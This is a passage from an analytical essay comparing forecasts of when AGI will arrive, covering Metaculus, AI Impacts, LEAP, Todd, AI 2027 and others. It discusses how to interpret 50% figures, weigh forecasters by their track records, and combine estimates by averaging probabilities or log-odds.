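His cut-off date is also ambiguous, because he says progress will start to slow if transformative systems have not arrived "by 2029". If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, his percentages imply an annual hazard of about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If it runs only to the end of 2028, the annual hazard is 20% before the cut-off and 9% after it. He predicts a substantial fall in the annual hazard once growth in chips and staff slows, and only the earlier cut-off produces one.

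Forecasters on Metaculus reach 50% at about the same time. Their median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032 in a copy from 15 March 2026 kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 on Metaculus's own list in late July. The date has changed little overall. A 2025 copy had a median of July 2032, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2027 to December 2041. All three medians predate METR's November report on Anthropic, which led several other forecasters to move their dates.

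The requirements may explain part of the wait. To qualify, a system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari or do something equivalent, according to another page on Longterm Wiki. Metaculus also has a question about an easier milestone, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An old copy of that question shows a median of December 2026, but by July 2026 the median had moved to August 2028, while many individual forecasters were moving their dates earlier.

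The market site Manifold has a play-money version of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which resolves by the same criteria. In spring 2026 its expected year was 2036, almost four years later than the Metaculus forecast. The gap may arise because the expected year is a mean, which a long tail of late dates pulls later than the median. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens, the median wait is about 69% of the mean wait (the natural logarithm of 2). A mean of ten years from spring 2026 would then give a median of seven years, in 2033. This agreement with Metaculus adds little evidence, since the market had only 23 traders and they could copy the Metaculus forecast.

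### Surveys with later dates

In September 2026, AI Impacts published a new round of its survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous round, from October 2023. But AI Impacts had collected the new answers 21 months earlier, in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1, with a 50% time horizon of 40 minutes, was among the leading models. By spring 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours.

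The survey therefore shows what researchers thought at the end of 2024. If their median had kept moving five years earlier every 14 months, it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. This shows how much the delay could matter, but it isn't a good prediction because past medians have moved erratically. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. In a list ordered by publication date, the survey would look newer than LEAP's spring results, although LEAP's panelists answered 16 months later.

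The researchers' earlier answers also conflicted with one another. In the 2023 round, they gave machines a 25% chance of being able to do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, 80,000 Hours reports. AI research is one of those tasks, so the chance of machines being able to do it can't be lower than the chance of their being able to do every task.

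The dates that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for LEAP assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Removing that assumption gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For superforecasters, the same adjustment gives 40% by 2047.

The conversion is only approximate, because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 30%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, so the conversion gives 40% whatever the order, but the true median of their unconditional chances for 2050 depends on who gave which answer.

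| Conditional answers of the 100%, 80% and 30% panelists | Overall chances by 2050 | True median |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 20%, 72%, 15% | 20% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 50%, 72%, 6% | 50% |

With hundreds of panelists the error is probably smaller, but only their individual answers could show how large it is.

LEAP also dates AGI from when its panel agrees that it exists, which could be some time after a company starts selling it. A two-year delay would matter little for a date around 2050, but a lot for a forecast of 2028. The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100 and a system that most panelists fail to recognise, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that AGI never arrives.

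Another answer from the same survey suggests that many panelists expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to agriculture's (24% for level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale and 11% for level 10). That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because a few very high answers can raise an average without changing a median. Still, LEAP's AGI date alone could mislead someone who wants to know how soon AI will change the world.

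### The same percentage at different dates

The table puts these estimates in rough order of date, together with two from earlier sections.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Condition | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war (stated in 2023) | November 2026 |
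| Hassabis | Full range of human cognition | Two to three years, no probability | None stated | October 2026 |
| Todd | AI with transformative effects | 40% by about 2029, 70% before 2036 | No major pause | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | Four tests, including robotics | 50% by October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 45% by the start of 2033 | None stated | 2025 |
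| Manifold | Same four tests | Mean date of 2036 | None | Spring 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption (2023 wording) | December 2024 |
| LEAP's experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 | None after the conversion | April–May 2026 |

The table rows for Todd and LEAP's experts both include a 40% estimate, but for dates about two decades apart. The disagreement is easier to see when all the forecasts are compared at the same date. By the end of 2032, Todd's scenarios imply a chance of nearly 60%, and Metaculus's forecast is about 50%. LEAP's experts must be below 20%, since they reach that level only in 2039.

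Part of the gap exists because people are predicting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi lists several things people may mean by timelines, including when AI gains a particular capability, when it has a particular effect on the physical world, and when human decisions stop changing the outcome. A person could consistently expect minimal AGI by 2028 and LEAP's AGI much later, because LEAP requires AI to beat strong professionals in every desk occupation. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, since Hassabis's standard is at least as high as LEAP's on ability and he expects AI to meet it about 20 years earlier.

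### What a figure near 50% can mean

Some of these figures are 50% by construction. Metaculus and AI Impacts report medians, which are the dates by which the forecast probability reaches 50%, so only the date is informative. Legg and Todd instead chose a period and estimated the probability of AGI within it, so their percentages are informative.

The date at which a forecast reaches 50% can also hide large changes elsewhere in the curve. Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt had given full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. As he explains in the Redwood Research post on his revised timelines, he then lowered these to about 15% and 45%. The chance of early automation fell by two fifths, while the figure near 50% moved only five points. (He has since moved towards shorter timelines again.)

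A figure near 50% can also combine two very different expectations. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 13% chance every year, which adds up to 50% over five years. Another thinks it equally likely that AI will soon automate its own research, in which case AGI has a 90% chance within five years, or that it won't, in which case the chance is 10%. This forecaster's overall figure is also 50%:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

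If five years pass without AGI, the steady forecaster still gives 50% for the next five. The second forecaster now sees only a 10% chance of being in the fast case. If the chances in each case stay the same, the new forecast is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%. News can also change the second forecast much more than the first. For example, clear proof that automated research works would raise it from 50% to 90%. Todd's scenarios have the same form as the second forecast, as does the average of a group in which half the members say 90% and half say 10%, even though no member believes 50%.

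Finally, people may say "50%" because they don't know. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that many people who answer "50" to a probability question are using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, with no number in mind. This produces a spike at 50 in survey answers. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2000) found, in a large sample of adolescents and adults, that children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers said 50 more often. People also said it more often about events they felt they couldn't control, and less often when asked about the percentage of a population affected instead of a single person's risk. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later noted that showing people a scale from 0 to 100% reduces the spike.

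Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring Risk Perceptions*, tested the explanation more directly. They asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether the person did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, 2005) found that people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the options they are given and then adjust too little. Someone asked whether AGI will arrive by 2035, yes or no, would start near 50%, but would start near 25% for each period if asked to choose among four.

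Professional AI forecasters are more used to probabilities than most people in these studies, and several of them build detailed models, so the findings don't show that they mean "I don't know" when they say 50%. But AGI is a one-off event that hardly anyone feels able to control, and interviewers usually ask about it without showing a scale. A "fifty-fifty" in a podcast is therefore more suspect than a Metaculus median, which comes from a full probability distribution.

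Ignorance doesn't justify answering 50% for every date. Someone who says 50% by 2030 and also 50% by 2040 is implying that AGI has no chance of arriving in between. Follow-up questions can reveal such problems and help clarify what the person means by 50%.

| Question to the forecaster | Answer from a steady curve | Answer from a soon-or-late view | Answer from someone who doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
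| How likely is it five years later? | Clearly more likely, perhaps 70% | Only slightly more likely | About 50% again |
| What could you learn next year that would change your figure most? | Several things, each with a modest effect | One development that would move it to 90% or 10% | Nothing in particular |
| How likely is each of these four periods? | Figures that agree with the earlier answer | Most of the probability in the earliest and latest periods | About 25% each |
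| Is this a good estimate, or do you not know the chances? | An estimate, with reasons | An estimate, with reasons for both cases | "I don't know" |

No single question is enough to distinguish a forecaster who expects AGI either soon or late from one who simply doesn't know when to expect it. Both can give a figure that barely changes over five years, but only the first can say what would determine whether AGI arrives soon or late.

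Todd answers most of these questions in his published reasoning. He gives a higher figure for a later date, names the developments that would distinguish his scenarios and acknowledges how uncertain he is about the numbers. Metaculus publishes its quartiles, so readers can see how its forecast changes with the date, but a pooled curve can't show whether individual users spread the probability steadily over time or expect AGI either soon or much later. Legg's 50% is harder to interpret. Reports of it give a date for minimal AGI and a rough delay before full AGI, but no probability for any earlier or later year. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 35% in his latest forecast falls in the early 2030s and how much falls far later.

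## Weighing forecasters by their record and combining estimates

Someone choosing between published estimates might trust the forecasters who have been right before. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI itself, but many people have predicted AI's test scores, revenue and effects on work, and enough outcomes are now known to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI actually achieved on four tests.

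| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each test, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the results were independent. The main cause of all four is probably that language models improved faster than most people expected. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

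An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, superforecasters by the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, who used his knowledge of machine learning, did best.

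LEAP's panelists made the same kind of error in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, that meant solving five of only 15 problems. The four previous leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had.

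The broadest recent comparison is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored forecasts from several groups, including his own as a LEAP panelist, against about 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
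| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

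Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He blames his own errors partly on hedging between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

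The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the September proof, which could take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd chose the questions and marked his own answers. The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far, and his revenue forecast may turn out too high. The comparison is good evidence that people underestimated progress on checkable work, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate how soon AI will be able to do everything else.

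Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and too high for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%). But they expected leading AI companies to earn $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in AI publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Moving every AGI date earlier by a fixed amount would therefore be a poor correction.

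### Forecasts that were too early

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to measure how much slower actual progress has been. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed its main events, from automated coding to superintelligence, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, they would take 32 to 51 months, which moves them to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

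The results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure also depends on the grading method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the central path from their original model, but at 66% against their published curve, which contained an error. Their prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored badly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up, as one of them explained in a comment at Second Thoughts. They published their predictions and gradings in a spreadsheet, so readers can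 check these choices.

By August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though events have happened later than it predicted.

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one came true. That was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. All three settled predictions by company leaders failed:

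- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

These failures are compatible with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A forecast counts as "missed" whether it comes true a month late or ten years late. The site also looks for the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than the median estimates the same people would give if asked.

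The fourth failure shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the criterion. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger graded this by whether radiologists had lost work. Their number grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which refutes Hinton's advice about training but doesn't show whether software had become better at reading scans.

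Predictions of human-level AI have failed before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a deadline that hasn't passed yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the event precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance.

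A count of hits and misses can be hard to interpret without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. Counts are also hard to interpret when some predictions are still unresolved. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, which is itself partly a forecast, one as wrong and four as impossible to judge yet.

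### From short-run accuracy to AGI

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so if someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the outcome can't show whether they were a good forecaster. To judge them, we need their forecasts on many other questions.

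Those other questions mostly have short deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can test forecasters on AGI directly. It also calls the use of short-term records to weight long-term forecasts an open problem. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Even 300 days, though, is less than a tenth of the time from now to the end of 2035.

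Some direct evidence suggests that accuracy on short-term questions does little to show who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. If people with opposite views on AGI predict next year's benchmark results equally well, we can't use the accuracy of those predictions to decide whose AGI forecast to believe.

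Some questions from the 2022 tournament were more directly about AGI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to 1, because both groups had expected it. Years without AGI therefore provide little evidence about which forecaster is more accurate when both considered it unlikely.

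Many AGI forecasts also depend on a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, and skill at ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier. Researchers don't yet know how much the systems have improved since then, so for now an AI's success in a forecasting tournament is a weak reason to adopt its AGI date.

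Company leaders are different because they know things that others don't. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of models, but notes that they tend to be optimistic about AI and benefit from hype. One response is to use their forecasts but allow for later dates. Todd's rule multiplies the forecast wait by one to three, so six months becomes six to 18. Under this rule, Hassabis's two to three years from October 2026 becomes two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule comes from forecasts of a few months, and nobody has shown that it works for longer ones.

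### Forecasters who share evidence

Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But the median didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends, partly because many of the questions involved quantities that change slowly.

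Errors that forecasters share don't cancel. Suppose n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the correlation r between forecasters' errors is 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can't exceed 1/r, or 2, however many people join. AGI forecasters' errors may well be that correlated, since they study the same benchmarks and METR reports, and many read one another's work.

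*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, partly by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that this speedup was doubling roughly every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. With his other inputs, that change moves the method's date from late 2027 to May 2028. Kokotajlo had a good reason to listen to them, but averaging his forecast with theirs afterwards counts their opinion twice.

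The three methods that the group used in August gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call somewhat encouraging. It helps to know that the result doesn't depend on whether the measure is time horizon, programmer speed-up or revenue. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same model, so an error in that model would affect every date.

### Two ways to average

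The simplest rule is the weighted average of probabilities. For forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, it is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The other common rule averages log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + w₂ ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)] + …

The forecaster then converts the result back into a probability.

Averaging probabilities makes sense if each forecast comes from a different theory and exactly one theory is right. If each forecast is weighted by the chance that its theory is right, the weighted average is the correct overall probability. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if every forecast is an imperfect reading of the evidence. Log-odds averaging also treats a change from 1% to 2% as much larger than one from 50% to 51%, as Bayes' rule does.

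Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give the most different results when one forecast is extreme. Combining Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% with a forecast of 50%, at equal weights, gives 25% if one averages probabilities but only 6% if one averages log-odds. A forecast of zero, given any weight, would make the log-odds result zero. Averaging log-odds is therefore risky when a forecaster may be overconfident, while averaging probabilities can give too high a figure if the low forecast rests on good evidence.

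Neither rule can give a result outside the range of the forecasts, which is a flaw when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 30%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Combining the two likelihood ratios gives 93%, but either average gives 70%. Averaging is more accurate than combining likelihood ratios when the forecasters have seen the same evidence, as AGI forecasters mostly have.

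### A combined estimate

Imagine a forecaster who wants the chance that AI will do any remote job as well as a skilled professional by the end of 2033, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The forecaster has three invented estimates for the same event, date and condition. A prior gives 15%, an extrapolated trend gives 45%, and a model of AI speeding up AI research gives 70%. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average probability is:

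0.2 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% + 0.3 × 70% = 46.5%

The log-odds of the three estimates are −1.73, −0.20 and 0.85. Their weighted average is −0.19, which converts to about 45%. The table adds two people who accept the same three estimates but trust the methods differently. Its last column shows the average probability if new evidence persuades everyone that AI won't speed up AI research beyond the current trend, which lowers the 70% estimate to 45%.

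| Weights on prior, trend and feedback | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities if the 70% falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 46.5% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 51.5% | 50% | 39% |

The choice of rule changes these figures by at most three points, while the choice of weights changes them by more than 16. The three people disagree about different things, even though all of them might describe their view as "somewhere under or around 50%". The people at 46.5% and 51.5% differ only over how much to trust the feedback model, so they would agree completely if the evidence ruled out a speed-up. The person at 35% would still disagree with them because that person has a different prior, and measurements of AI companies' research speed won't resolve that difference.

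A fourth person might get 46.5% from all three methods. Their combined figure would be the same as the first person's, but a reader could be more confident that it didn't depend on the weights. Forecasters should therefore publish the separate estimates as well as the combined one.

One can also object to including the prior as a separate estimate. The trend-based 45% should already combine a prior with evidence, so averaging it with the 15% discounts that evidence. Going from 15% to 45% takes a likelihood ratio of 4.6. Averaging the log-odds of the two figures with equal weight gives about 28%, which corresponds to a ratio of only 2.2. This discount can be reasonable if the forecaster doubts the evidence, but someone who had already discounted the trend for being based on flawed benchmarks would be discounting it twice.

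The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues show a different source of disagreement. Each author chose weights for the three methods, but the weights would matter little if all three methods gave similar dates. The authors' medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead at January 2029. They disagreed far more about how long it might take if things went slowly. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

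### A checklist for someone else's estimate

Before averaging two estimates, it makes sense to check that they refer to the same event, date and condition, because otherwise the average has no clear meaning.

| Check | What to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What must the AI be able to do, and who decides whether it can? | The forecaster says "AGI" without defining it |
| Date | Is the deadline the start or the end of the year, and how likely is AGI five years later? | There is a range of years but no probability |
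| Condition | Does the figure assume no slowdown, or that AGI will arrive eventually? | The headline leaves out the assumption |
| Prior | What probability would the forecaster have given before seeing the recent evidence? | The starting figure already includes that evidence |
| Evidence | How much more likely is this evidence if AGI is near than if it is far? | One model's success appears as several separate reasons |
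| Feedback | Does the current trend already include AI's help with research? | The forecaster adds a speed-up to a trend that contains it |
| Limits | When might chips, electricity or staff run short, and which abilities are furthest behind? | Growth simply continues at today's rate |
| Weights | Which method matters most, and what would other reasonable weights give? | Only the combined figure is available |
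| What would change it | Which result in the next year would move the figure, and by how much? | The forecaster treats every possible result as support |
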